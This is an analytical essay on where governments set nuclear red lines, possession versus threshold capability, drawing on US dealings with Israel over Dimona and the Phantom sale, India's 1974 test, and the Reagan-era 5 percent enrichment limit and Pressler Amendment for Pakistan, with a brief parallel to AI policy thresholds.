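# Weapon possession or threshold capability as the trigger of a red line, in nuclear policy and in AI

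## What a red line is, and the steps between know-how and a nuclear weapon

A red line is a limit that a government declares with a warning that crossing it will bring punishment or preventive action, such as sanctions, sabotage or war. The trigger is the act or state of affairs that counts as crossing it. Diplomats have used the phrase this way since the 1970s. Robinson, Diehl and Pack, in *Crossing the Red Line*, credit its recent prominence to disputes over chemical weapons in the Syrian civil war and over Iran's nuclear program. Israel's prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew a red line for Iran's program on a chart at the United Nations.

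A red line also implies a promise that a rival who stays below it will be safe, since otherwise the rival would have no reason to stop. The government therefore tolerates whatever falls short of the line, and how much that includes depends on where it puts the trigger. A possession line is crossed when the rival has a finished weapon, while a capability line is crossed earlier, when the rival could build one soon.

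A late red line may leave no time to act once a rival reaches it. An early one exposes states to threats even if they would never have built the weapon, and there have been many such states. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists nine states with nuclear weapons (including Israel, which has never declared any), four that gave them up, and 21 that explored the option but never acquired them. Three of the four that gave them up had inherited Soviet warheads. Excluding those three, 10 of the 31 states that explored the option acquired nuclear weapons. Not all of the other 21 stopped voluntarily. The United States threatened to withdraw its protection from South Korea in the 1970s, and outside force halted Iraq. Still, the 21 include Norway and Switzerland, which a government would have had to threaten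 if it treated every state that explored the option as a future nuclear power.

AI policy faces the same choice. Legislators, companies and researchers have enacted or proposed lines based on the amount of computation used to train a model, its measured abilities, or whether it acts or improves itself without human direction. Crossing most of the lines now in law or company policy triggers duties such as reporting or stronger safeguards, rather than force. The vocabulary for comparing triggers comes largely from the older nuclear cases.

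### From civil technology to a deliverable weapon

Nuclear latency is technical capacity relevant to nuclear weapons, whatever the intention behind it. A country with reactors, an enrichment plant and trained engineers has some latency. Levite and Dalton use the term more narrowly, for capacity that has built up without any plan for a weapon. In nuclear hedging, a government deliberately builds up latency to keep a weapons option open. A threshold state has gone further and could have a first nuclear device within months of deciding to build one. Levite and Dalton define this as roughly three to six months.

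Their scale runs from latency to a weapon ready for use. Fissile material is the specialized uranium or plutonium at the core of a nuclear weapon, and weaponization is turning that material into a working explosive device. All the times are rough estimates.

| Step | What the state has | Time to a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | General technical capacity, no weapons plan | More than 2 years |
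| Hedging | A weapons option created on purpose, still reversible | More than 6 months |
| Threshold | Programs for fissile material, basic weaponization and means of delivery | 3 to 6 months |
| Device nearly ready | Separate components for a crude first device, improvised delivery | Weeks |
| Almost ready weapons | Fissile cores and explosive packages, kept apart from each other and from their missiles or aircraft | Hours to days |
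| Deliverable weapons | Assembled warheads on delivery vehicles | None |

The upper limit of the threshold is unclear. Levite and Dalton judge that a state has arguably passed it once it has made fissile cores and weapon components, even if it has never assembled or tested anything. This position is nicknamed "a screwdriver's turn away", and they place India and Pakistan there during the 1990s. Their scale puts such a state weeks from a weapon, but elsewhere in their essay they say hours or days. A government that set its trigger here would have to specify which timeframe it meant.

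At the lower end of the scale, a peaceful program and a hedging one can look alike from outside. Levite and Dalton compare the early stages to the lower slopes of a mountain, where walkers share the path with climbers headed for the summit. A state's position on the scale also doesn't show which way it is heading. India exploded a device in 1974 but probably did not start producing a stockpile of weapon components until the 1980s or early 1990s. South Africa crossed the threshold quickly and in secret, and built a handful of bombs. Japan has had many of the capabilities needed for a weapon since the 1970s, with little public sign that it plans to build one.

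Five things have to mature before a state can make good on the option:

- fissile material;
- weaponization, including the work of fitting the device into a usable weapon;
- delivery vehicles;
- militarization, meaning the command arrangements, training, security and doctrine that let an army hold and use such weapons;
- a policy for holding the option back, exploiting it politically and moving fast if the decision comes.

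A state's nuclear material, warhead and missile need not be ready at the same time. One threshold state might have a large stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium but no warhead. It could build a crude device within months but need much longer to build one that a missile can carry. Another might have nearly finished its missile and warhead work and lack only the material, so it could have a weapon almost as soon as it got the material. Under a red line based on material, the first state would count as the greater danger.

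### Why governments count fissile material

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programs, classes uranium at 20 percent or above as highly enriched, and Levite and Dalton find few legitimate peaceful uses beyond that level. Weapons usually require about 90 percent.

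These percentages give a misleading idea of how much work remains to reach 90 percent. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 5 percent, a plant must remove some 860 of the heavier atoms, which leaves 7 in 140. Removing another 105 brings the mixture to 20 percent, or 7 in 35. Reaching 90 percent then requires removing only about 27 more. Real plants lose some uranium-235 on the way, and effort does not track the number of atoms exactly, but a state at 20 percent has done most of the work needed to reach 90. This is why negotiators argue so hard over levels that sound modest.

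The amount of material matters as much as its enrichment level. The IAEA measures this amount in significant quantities. Its safeguards glossary, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity*, defines one as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device "cannot be excluded". That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so a stock enriched to 60 percent reaches one significant quantity at about 42 kilograms. The definition allows for material lost in processing, and the IAEA warns in the glossary against confusing it with a critical mass. Inspectors use the unit to decide how much missing material they must be able to detect. The unit was never meant as proof that a state has a bomb, and a state can hold one significant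 quantity and still fail to build a working device.

Breakout time is the time a state would need, once it decided to, to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. It depends on the enrichment level and amount of the material the state already has, and on the speed of its plant. In *A Redline for Iran?*, Brewer and Miller (2021) estimated that Iran's breakout time at the end of 2021 was probably as little as a month, and that Iran would need another year or two to produce a weapon that a missile could deliver. On these estimates, anyone who read breakout time as the time to a deliverable weapon would have been wrong by a factor of twelve or more.

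Governments have good reasons to keep using the measure. Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, producing it takes an industrial effort, and inspectors can weigh the product. Levite and Dalton describe it as a bottleneck that outsiders can see and count comparatively well. The IAEA's mandate covers fissile material and the activities around it, but no international body has a standing mandate to look into warhead design, delivery vehicles or military preparations. Brewer and Miller conclude that in Iran, the work that follows production of the material would be much harder to detect and stop because inspectors do not track it.

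Breakout time makes a state look closer to a weapon than it is if the state has done no weaponization work. But a state that has quietly done that work in advance may need no more than the breakout time, and the people monitoring its uranium will have little way of knowing whether it has. Breakout time also covers only a rush to produce the material at known plants. A state could instead attempt a "sneak-out", producing the material at a hidden site, probably more slowly but with nobody tracking its progress. Gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that most enrichment plants now use, have made this easier than the founders of the inspection system expected, because a centrifuge plant can be small and hard to find.

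People inside a nuclear program also misjudge its progress. Iraqi scientists appear to have promised Saddam Hussein a faster pace than was technically possible, and an intelligence service that intercepted the promise might have believed it.

Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that Cold War analysts compared arsenals and combed treaties for loopholes while neglecting the Soviet goals that gave those things their significance. He sees the same preference for tangible indicators in early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb, which he thinks focused too much on setting a red line. His criticism has merit, because the significance of a uranium stock depends on whether the state wants a bomb or a bargaining chip. But a red line based on goals would require some way to observe them, whereas two governments can both check a quantity of uranium. Levite and Dalton, who also want more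 attention to motive, concede that intelligence about leaders' intentions is likely to be less reliable than technical evidence. Leaders have reasons to deceive, and technical staff sometimes act before anyone has made a formal decision.

### Four weaknesses and how rivals exploit them

A government can get around a red line without defying it by taking something the line fails to protect. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman 2015) argues that challengers look for such gray areas and take what they can by fait accompli, which means making a gain unilaterally and leaving the other side to decide whether reversing it is worth a fight. Altman tested the theory on the Berlin blockade, the Cuban missile crisis and a record of land seizures since 1918. Two thirds of the seizures targeted a gray area, such as an awkwardly placed island or an ambiguous border.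 That proportion is not direct evidence about uranium, which nobody can watch from across a border, but the mechanism applies to nuclear programs too, and Altman later worked out the nuclear version with Nicholas Miller.

On their account, a red line can be arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete. The four corresponding tests are whether the line is salient, precise, verifiable and complete. The examples below are invented.

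A red line is arbitrary if nothing distinguishes the point where it is drawn from the points around it. Suppose a government forbids its rival to enrich uranium beyond 37 percent. If the rival goes to 38, few allies will support a war over one percentage point, and a few months later the rival can go to 39. This tactic of advancing in steps too small to justify the threatened response is called salami slicing. A salient line is harder to cross this way because the first step across is visibly different in kind from the steps before it, as the first use of a weapon differs from any amount of preparation.

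A vague red line can lead to arguments about whether it has been crossed. If a government forbids a "large" enrichment plant, its rival could build a medium-sized one and run it while the government's allies spend a year arguing over whether it counts as large.

If a red line can't be verified, a rival can cross it and deny having done so. A ban on computer modeling of warheads might be clearly worded, but the work could go on in an ordinary office building, and the government that drew the line would have to threaten war based on a rumor.

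A line can pass all of those tests and still be incomplete. Suppose the rival agrees not to separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel, allows inspectors in and complies fully. It could still build a bomb from enriched uranium without breaking the agreement.

Fixing one weakness in a red line often creates another. Limits on enrichment are precise, and inspectors can check them at declared sites, but most of the numbers a negotiator might pick look arbitrary. As a trigger, a nuclear test has the advantage of being dramatic and hard to hide, but a state can build weapons without testing them or test without building a stockpile. The cases Levite and Dalton collect show that testing and arsenals are only loosely connected. In 1977 Soviet and American intelligence found South Africa preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert before it had produced any highly enriched uranium. The two powers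 pressed it not to test, but it later acquired bombs anyway. Brazil prepared two test shafts, never used them, and sealed the site in 1990 without ever having a weapon. A red line at testing would have missed South Africa's arsenal, and India would have crossed that line years before having an arsenal.

### The time left at the trigger

A line can be clear, checkable and hard to evade and still fall too late. The condition it has to meet fits on one line:

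time left at the trigger > time to detect + time to decide + time to act

The time left runs from the crossing of the red line to the point after which action no longer helps. That point may come before the rival has a weapon, for instance when the rival moves its nuclear material into a tunnel that no bomb can reach. Warning time is the part of the time left that remains once somebody has noticed the crossing.

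Suppose a government sets its trigger at the first significant quantity of uranium enriched to 90 percent, and its rival would need 16 weeks from there to build a device. Inspectors need 6 weeks to visit, take samples, wait for the laboratory and report, which leaves 10 weeks of warning. The cabinet and its allies need 8 weeks to agree on a response and the armed forces need 3 to carry it out, a total of 11, so the response comes a week too late. If the government instead sets the trigger at a stock of 60 percent uranium, 26 weeks from a device, it has 9 weeks to spare, but it risks attacking a rival that may have meant to stop at 60 percent. If it sets the trigger at finished components, 2 weeks from a device, the rival has the device before the inspectors report.

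Of these quantities, governments probably underestimate the time to decide the most. Based on past cases, Levite and Dalton expect policymakers to put off the choice, hoping that better information will arrive or that the failure will happen after they leave office. American officials debated what to do about China's program in the 1950s and 1960s, and about North Korea's from the late 1980s, without reaching a conclusion. Officials also tend to reject force against a state that is only approaching the threshold, because a strike may only delay the program and may convince the target that it needs the weapon after all. Sanctions can take years to hurt, so a government that plans to rely on them needs an earlier trigger than one prepared to bomb.

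### What the treaty leaves undefined

International law does not draw a clear red line short of a weapon. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons undertake "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" them and accept IAEA inspection. But the treaty defines neither manufacture nor acquisition, and it does not forbid members to stockpile highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. No general legal ban covers casting uranium into metal either, though this has few peaceful uses. A threshold state can therefore stay within the law. Inspections may even help it, because inspectors who confirm that all its declared material is present also confirm how far it has progressed toward a weapon.

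The negotiators knew this. According to Levite and Dalton, the common belief at the time was that many governments would renounce the bomb only if they could keep the means to change their minds in an emergency. The treaty therefore lets a member withdraw on ninety days' notice. Because a threshold state is defined as being three to six months from a weapon, its government could give notice on the day it decided to build and have a device at about the time its obligations lapsed, or not long afterwards, using material it had accumulated legally.

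The bargain worked fairly well while enrichment was difficult and hard to conceal. Under it, a government that wants to stop a rival before it possesses a weapon has no treaty breach to point to. Levite and Dalton ask whether the tipping point for action should be reaching the threshold or moving beyond it, but do not answer. They think an outright ban on threshold status would be politically, legally and technically infeasible, and propose heavier transparency obligations for states that reach the threshold. Until other governments agree on something like this, any red line short of a finished weapon is one that an individual state has drawn and worded for itself.

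## Israel in 1968 and 1969: a line at "introducing" nuclear weapons

From 1965 the Israeli government promised that Israel would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Neither Israel nor the United States had settled whether introducing a weapon meant owning it, deploying it, testing it or announcing it. The question became urgent in late 1968, when the United States was preparing to sell Israel fifty F-4 Phantoms, fighter-bombers that could carry nuclear weapons.

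Israel secretly began building a nuclear site at Dimona, in the Negev desert, in 1958. American teams visited about once a year, but the Israelis were good at hiding their work there. In *Israel crosses the threshold*, the historians Cohen and Burr (2006) date Israel's arrival at the nuclear threshold to late 1966. Some people in the CIA believed at the time that Israel had reached it, according to *The Battle over the NPT*, the National Security Archive's collection of declassified papers on the dispute. They did not tell the State Department, whose officials wrote on 31 December 1967 that they were "reasonably, though not entirely, confident" that Israel had no weapons program. American diplomats therefore entered the talks defending a line that some people in the CIA believed Israel had already crossed.

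### The Phantom talks

Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, negotiated for the United States with Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador in Washington and a future prime minister. Warnke first sought a limit that would apply well before Israel had a finished weapon. In October 1968 he proposed conditions that included inspections twice a year and full information on any program meant to give Israel a nuclear weapon capability.

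On 5 November Warnke handed Rabin a draft agreement. According to the minutes in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Rabin summed it up as requiring Israel not to test or deploy strategic missiles, not to acquire such missiles or nuclear weapons, to sign and ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and to accept inspections. Rabin asked whether Israel would be refused Phantoms unless it accepted these conditions. Warnke replied that he would recommend refusing them.

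Rabin returned three days later and refused. He said Israel had not come to "mortgage the sovereignty of the State of Israel", according to a second *Memorandum of Conversation* from the Office of the Historian. Warnke pointed to a clause in the sales contract that let the United States cancel in "unusual and compelling circumstances". He said he would regard it as such a circumstance if Israel went ahead with its missile and nuclear programs. Rabin also objected to the word "inspect", saying that a visitor to Dimona was a guest. Warnke offered to write "visit" instead, but he wanted access to missile sites as well as Dimona, the only site the existing arrangement covered. The next day, President Johnson decided to sell the planes without conditions, according to the Office of the Historian's *Volume Summary*.

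Warnke could now only try to establish what the promise meant. On 12 November he and Rabin argued over the definitions of "introduction" and "nuclear weapons". Rabin held that nobody could deploy an untested device as a weapon, so introducing one required a test. Warnke answered that the United States had not tested the Hiroshima bomb before dropping it. According to a 1969 American policy paper, Rabin thought that introduction also required a country to make its possession public. The paper was declassified in the same file as Richardson's *Israel's Nuclear Program* (1969), a memo from the under secretary of state to the president. In a 1996 interview, Warnke told Cohen that Rabin's definition had made him realize Israel already had the bomb.

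The two men settled the sale by exchanging letters, though each government kept its own definition of "introducing" nuclear weapons. In his letter, Warnke accepted the Israeli promise and added that the United States would treat "physical possession and control of nuclear arms" as introduction (Jewish Virtual Library, *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, 1968). Rabin worried that the letter might suggest Israel agreed with this. Warnke assured him by telephone that it did not, and was ready to change the last sentence.

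The United States could penalize a breach of its definition by canceling any Phantoms it had not yet delivered. But deliveries were due to begin in September 1969, and each one would leave fewer planes to withhold, until none were left.

### The last wire

In February 1969, a month after Richard Nixon became president, Warnke (1969), in *Stopping the Introduction of Nuclear Weapons Into the Middle East*, warned the new secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, that Israel might already have nuclear weapons or be very close to having them. In April Joseph Sisco, the State Department's senior official for the region, told the secretary of state that Israel might follow a "last wire" concept, with every component of a weapon at hand, "awaiting only final assembly and testing". Cohen and Burr stress that the intelligence was so incomplete that officials did not know whether Israel was days or even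 hours from an assembled weapon. Israel may already have passed that point, since the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) dates its first device to 1967.

A possession line is hard to enforce against a government that owns all the parts of a bomb but has not joined them. The government can say truthfully that it has no bomb, then assemble one overnight in a building that no inspector has entered. Warnke's letter did not settle whether a full set of parts counted as possession.

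In April 1969 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a secret policy review. He asked officials to consider separately what to do if Israel completed a device and only the Americans knew, and if the Arab states also knew that Israel was ready to deploy. Defense officials wanted to pressure Israel by threatening its supply of conventional arms, and put the chance of getting assurances without a public confrontation at about 75 percent. State Department officials objected that an Israel short of conventional arms would have more reason to build nuclear ones. They also wanted to save American leverage for a peace settlement with the Arabs.

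Officials disagreed less about where to draw the line, which had moved a long way from Warnke's first list. The State Department proposed that Israel sign the NPT with a tacit understanding that the treaty allowed anything short of a completed explosive device. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, said in June that if Israel signed and promised not to deploy nuclear weapons, "we could live with a secret research and development program". At the same meeting, the CIA's representative reported that Israel had 11 missiles and would have 25 to 30 by the end of 1970, ten of them reportedly with nuclear warheads. In July, officials told Nixon that the aim was to stop Israel "from assembling completed explosive devices". They would accept any work short of final assembly, the step they were least able to detect.

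In *Israeli Nuclear Program*, a memo to Nixon of 19 July 1969, Kissinger explained that the Israelis thought they could possess nuclear weapons as long as they did not test, deploy or publicize them. He recommended, according to the Nixon Foundation's summary, that Israel reaffirm its promise not to "introduce" nuclear weapons, with "introduction" defined as possession. But he also argued, in a passage quoted by Ynetnews, that public knowledge of Israeli weapons was "almost as dangerous as possession itself". American officials feared that the Soviet Union would respond to an Israeli bomb by putting nuclear weapons into Egypt. If that was the main danger, a promise to keep the bomb secret, which Israel was willing to give, would remove much of it.

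### The Nixon and Meir understanding

By mid-July Nixon was "leery" of using the Phantoms as leverage. Packard and Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, nevertheless met Rabin on 29 July and asked whether Israel would sign the NPT, whether "non-introduction" meant "non-possession", and whether Israel would refrain from producing or deploying its Jericho missile. They had no leverage, and Rabin answered none of the questions. In September the State Department advised Nixon that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb", although some analysts doubted that it had assembled a complete one.

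On 26 September Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone. Historians have found no record of what they said. Nixon told his ambassador to Israel that he had dictated one, but when one of Kissinger's staff asked for it in December, Kissinger wrote "have never seen" on the request. The best surviving evidence is a secondhand account in a memo Kissinger wrote to Nixon after the meeting. Kissinger reminded him that the president had told Meir his main concern was that Israel make "no visible introduction of nuclear weapons" and undertake no test program.

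Cohen and Burr fill the gap with what they call informed speculation. They think Meir probably acknowledged, openly or tacitly, that Israel had a weapons capability, which would have made it absurd to press her on possession. She may also have assured Nixon that Israel regarded the bomb as a last resort. This is plausible because Meir had believed since the early 1960s that Israel should tell the Americans the truth, and Nixon said on television in 1992 that he had known for certain that Israel had the bomb. Still, no available document shows the two leaders agreeing on terms. The formula usually given for their understanding (no test, no declaration, no visibility) comes from the National Security Archive's reading of later papers.

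The next exchange is better documented. On 15 October Rabin told Richardson that introduction meant "the transformation from a non-nuclear weapon country into a nuclear weapon country", and noted that the wording followed the NPT. Richardson reported to Nixon that this did not directly answer the question. Read strictly, the definition committed Israel to almost nothing, because the NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Israel had not done so, and no later action could make it a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

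Kissinger preferred to tie the wording to another part of the treaty, in which non-nuclear states agree not to manufacture or acquire nuclear weapons. He had asked Rabin how a country could become a nuclear power without possessing such weapons, and Rabin had said only that Israel preferred its own formulation. Kissinger still advised Nixon to accept Israel's wording, writing that it would give the administration a "rationale for standing down".

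In February 1970, Rabin told Kissinger that Israel did not intend to sign the NPT. The White House ended the visits to Dimona without informing lower-level officials, one of whom was still trying to schedule a visit in June. That July, Rabin repeated Israel's old promise about nuclear arms on American television and said, "Israel is not a nuclear country," according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Israel Repeat Promise On Nuclear Arms*.

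Scholars call the resulting posture opacity, meaning that a state keeps an arsenal it neither tests nor declares. Israel has kept to it for more than half a century. It made no public display of its weapons even when it was in serious danger during the 1973 war. In 1975 the State Department refused to tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence was convinced of it. A 2024 Washington Post opinion piece, *Israel has nukes. It's time to admit it*, complained that US employees with security clearances still could not say openly that Israel has nuclear weapons. *Israel's NC3 Profile*, a paper on the country's nuclear command system, traces a long-standing Israeli principle of keeping nuclear parts, such as the cores of bombs, apart from the forces that would deliver them, but leaves open whether Israel still follows it. If it does, officials applying Warnke's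 definition would still have to decide whether separated parts count as a weapon.

### India's explosion in 1974

India did the reverse on 18 May 1974, when it exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The label sounded less strange then than it does now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with nuclear explosives for excavation and mining. But a device that can dig a harbor can also destroy a city, and the NPT forbids its non-nuclear members to make nuclear explosives for either purpose. India had never joined, so the test did not violate the treaty. No country attacked India in response, but Canada, which had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium, stopped its nuclear cooperation with it, and the main exporting countries began to coordinate their controls on nuclear technology.

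Levite and Dalton date India's nuclear arsenal to the 1980s at the earliest. It tested again in 1998 and then declared itself a nuclear-weapon state.

A test had seemed a reliable sign of an arsenal because the first nuclear powers after the United States tested as much to announce their weapons as to check their designs, and at first no treaty or accepted norm discouraged testing. The drafters of the NPT could therefore use an explosion to separate the states with nuclear weapons from the rest. Once a test was likely to bring diplomatic trouble, a government had a reason to skip it, as Israel did, or to call it something else, as India did. The expectation that a state would test its weapons still persisted, for instance in the 2012 argument that Iran would test before deploying.

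### How a line at testing performs

A line at testing is salient, since a rival cannot carry out one percent of a test to see whether anyone objects.

A line at testing is also precise if the government that draws it forbids every nuclear explosion. If it forbids only weapons tests, the rival can claim a peaceful purpose. The other half of the Israeli line, announcement, is much vaguer. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave photographs of the site to a British newspaper. Readers around the world then had good reason to believe that Israel had the bomb, but the Israeli government had announced nothing. The declassified papers also differ on whether crossing the line took both a test and an announcement. Rabin's definition in 1968 seems to have required both, while Kissinger in 1969 understood that either would break the promise, so a secret test would cross Kissinger's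 line but arguably not Rabin's.

Outsiders can usually verify a test from a distance, with seismometers, air samples and satellites. This made a test much easier to verify than activity at Dimona, where the Americans on the last visit, in 1969, complained that they could not carry out a "full examination". But remote detection is not infallible. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash, of the kind a nuclear explosion produces, over the ocean south of Africa. A White House panel concluded that it was probably not a nuclear explosion. Some analysts still believe it was an Israeli test, and no government has admitted to one.

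The line fails because a state can build a simple bomb without a nuclear test, as Warnke had already indicated when he mentioned Hiroshima. The physicist Frank Barnaby argues that designers of basic nuclear weapons would be confident enough to rely on non-nuclear testing, so a state could build and deploy such weapons in secret. A test ban makes advanced designs, such as hydrogen bombs, harder to develop with confidence, but it does little to stop a state that would be satisfied with a simple bomb.

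A test is also a poor guide to how much time other governments have to act. After India's explosion, they had years before India had an arsenal. In Israel's case the weapons came first, so a government that waited for an explosion would have had no warning.

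## Pakistan from 1984 to 1990: a 5 percent enrichment limit and a law about possession

The United States drew two red lines for Pakistan within about a year, one on capability and one on possession, which makes Pakistan the closest historical comparison between the two kinds of line. In September 1984 President Ronald Reagan warned Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia ul-Haq, not to enrich uranium above 5 percent. In 1985 Congress made aid to Pakistan depend on the US president certifying each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. By mid-1986 American officials had evidence that Pakistan had exceeded the 5 percent limit, but aid continued until October 1990.

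The United States had already enforced an earlier trigger, the Symington Amendment, a 1976 law that barred aid to countries outside the NPT that began enriching uranium for weapons. In April 1979 the Carter administration suspended aid to Pakistan under this law after discovering an enrichment plant at Kahuta. That December, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the route for American aid to the Afghan guerrillas. According to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013), the Reagan administration got Congress to waive the amendment for five years, on condition that aid would stop if Pakistan tested a nuclear weapon.

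In 1982 American diplomats and intelligence officers found Pakistani agents trying to buy metal hemispheres abroad of the kind used in nuclear devices. Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia, who denied everything. Walters concluded that Zia either did not know what his agents were doing or was a "superb and patriotic liar", according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. That December Reagan gave Zia a list of limits. Pakistan was not to assemble or test a nuclear device, pass on the technology, violate international safeguards, or extract plutonium from spent fuel without inspection. The list left out uranium enrichment, which Pakistan was doing at Kahuta, so Pakistan could have respected every limit and still produced the material for a bomb.

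### The letter of September 1984

In the summer of 1984 Zia told the American ambassador, Deane Hinton, that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5 percent. Officials in Washington wanted this promise in writing, with a warning attached, but disagreed about how strong the warning should be. Burr (2015), in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, describes a memo of 24 August that set out the choices. In the mildest version, enrichment above the limit would "have the gravest impact". In the bluntest, Washington would "terminate its security assistance program". The Defense Department preferred the mildest version. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which advised the president on treaties and the spread of weapons, wanted an explicit threat to end aid.

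ACDA's director, Kenneth Adelman, wrote to Reagan on 4 September that imprecise language might lead Zia to expect aid even if he began, in effect, to stockpile nuclear weapons. Adelman thought Congress would then end the aid whatever the president wanted. A plain warning was therefore also the best way to protect the alliance.

In the letter he sent on 12 September, quoted in The Express Tribune's *Ziaul Haq broke promise to US on uranium enrichment*, Reagan thanked Zia for "the assurances you gave Ambassador Hinton". He added that enrichment above 5 percent would have the same significance as the activities he had warned Zia about in person, and "the same implications for our security program and relationship". Reagan had told Zia in 1982 that some of those activities would end US aid to Pakistan, so Zia could infer the threat from the two warnings. But Reagan did not write that aid would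 stop, and the draft talking points for Hinton, who was to deliver the letter, contained no penalty.

Zia replied on 7 November. He denied that Pakistan intended to make or explode a nuclear device, and did not mention the 5 percent limit. Staff at the National Security Council were disappointed and wanted to press him for measures that the United States could verify. The following March, the administration notified Congress that it would supply Pakistan with 500 Sidewinder air defense missiles.

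### What Washington knew by 1986

In May 1986 Stephen Solarz, a Democratic congressman, visited Pakistan and told Zia that, judging by American intelligence, Kahuta was producing weapons-grade uranium. Pakistani officials denied it and rejected independent verification as an intrusion on Pakistan's sovereignty.

On 16 June Adelman sent the White House an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency memo, *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program and US Security Assistance* (1986), asking whether the administration would stand by the president's "red lines". He reported that Pakistan had been enriching above 5 percent and had reached levels high enough to produce "one or more nuclear devices". He wrote that Zia "has lied to us again" and would keep lying if the United States only talked. He wanted to make Zia choose between American aid and the enrichment program.

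The administration soon protected Pakistan from another government's red line. On 21 June the Soviet Union warned Zia that Pakistan could now build nuclear weapons and that Moscow would not tolerate it. Within two days Washington had in effect told Moscow to leave Pakistan alone, according to *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, a newspaper report from that autumn. Two of the newspaper's sources thought the Pakistanis might have taken this as approval of their program, though a senior official disagreed.

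When Pakistan's prime minister, Mohammad Khan Junejo, visited Washington in July, Adelman wanted officials to tell him that all military sales had stopped while the administration reviewed its policy, but the State Department's briefing book suggested only tacit threats. Junejo repeated the 5 percent promise to the press. A year later Michael Armacost, the under secretary of state for political affairs, told Zia that American information showed Pakistan was enriching uranium above 90 percent, the level some analysts later proposed as a red line for Iran. Zia laughed off the charge and said the United States "will have to accept my word".

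### Why no penalty followed

Perhaps the limit failed because 5 percent was an arbitrary number, which is easy to exceed in small steps. American officials had trouble remembering it. Two months after Reagan's letter, National Security Council staff wrote about a 3 percent limit, and the deputy national security adviser, John Poindexter, made the same mistake in a handwritten note. It would also have been hard to persuade Congress to break with an ally over uranium enriched to 6 percent.

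The record does not fit this explanation well. Five percent was the top of the usual range for power-reactor fuel. Zia said the plant was for research and fuel technology, so on his own account Pakistan had little reason to go higher. Washington also faced more than a breach of one percentage point. By the time Adelman and Armacost complained, they believed Pakistan had reached or nearly reached weapons grade, and their colleagues worried mainly about how a penalty would affect the Afghan war.

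A more serious weakness was that Reagan set no limit on the number of centrifuges or on the stock of 5 percent uranium. Enriching uranium to 5 percent is most of the work of reaching 90 percent. Pakistan could have kept its promise for years while adding centrifuges and stockpiling 5 percent uranium, then quickly enriched the stock to 90 percent. Instead, it broke the promise and continued to receive the aid.

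The Afghan war explains the American response better. In September 1985 CIA analysts judged that if Washington cut aid, Zia would reduce his support for the Afghan resistance and might fall from power. In July 1987 State Department officials prepared to tell Congress that a hasty reaction might weaken the president's position in talks with the Soviets about Afghanistan. A senior official who monitored the Pakistani program told the newspaper in 1986 that the administration would not come down on Pakistan even if it found a bomb in Zia's basement.

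Two comparisons support this explanation. The first is with 1979, when the United States cut off aid because Pakistan was building an enrichment plant. Building a plant is an earlier step than enriching to 5 percent, yet the Carter administration enforced that trigger, before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made Pakistan indispensable.

The second comparison is with an amendment that Solarz sponsored in 1985, which set no numerical limit. It required the United States to cut off aid to any country that illegally tried to obtain American goods for a nuclear explosive. In July 1987 customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani-born businessman who was trying to buy beryllium and a special steel used in centrifuges. A jury convicted him in December. The State Department's intelligence bureau judged that the purchasing network could not exist without the Pakistani government's "approval,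 protection, and funding". In January 1988 Reagan invoked the amendment and waived its penalty on the same day. He thus spared Pakistan after prosecutors had proved a breach in court, as he had after the secret breach at Kahuta.

Some officials also opposed penalties because they thought aid restrained Pakistan's nuclear work. The CIA analysts expected Zia to speed that work up if aid were cut off. This view was convenient during the war, but it was also plausible. By June 1979, two months after Carter suspended aid, Carter's officials thought their efforts to stop the spread of nuclear technology in South Asia had "reached a dead end". The invasion changed their priorities within the year, before they could find out whether a longer suspension would have worked.

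### The Pressler Amendment

In 1985 Senator John Glenn and others wanted to stop aid unless the president certified that Pakistan neither possessed nor was developing a nuclear weapon. The State Department had already concluded that Pakistan was developing one, so Reagan could hardly have certified this. The White House and its supporters in Congress won a weaker version, named after Senator Larry Pressler, which dropped the words about development.

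The law originally covered most economic and military aid, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000). Congress later narrowed it to military aid, but the condition remains in the U.S. Code. For each year of aid, the president must certify in writing "that Pakistan does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that American aid "will reduce significantly the risk that Pakistan will possess" one.

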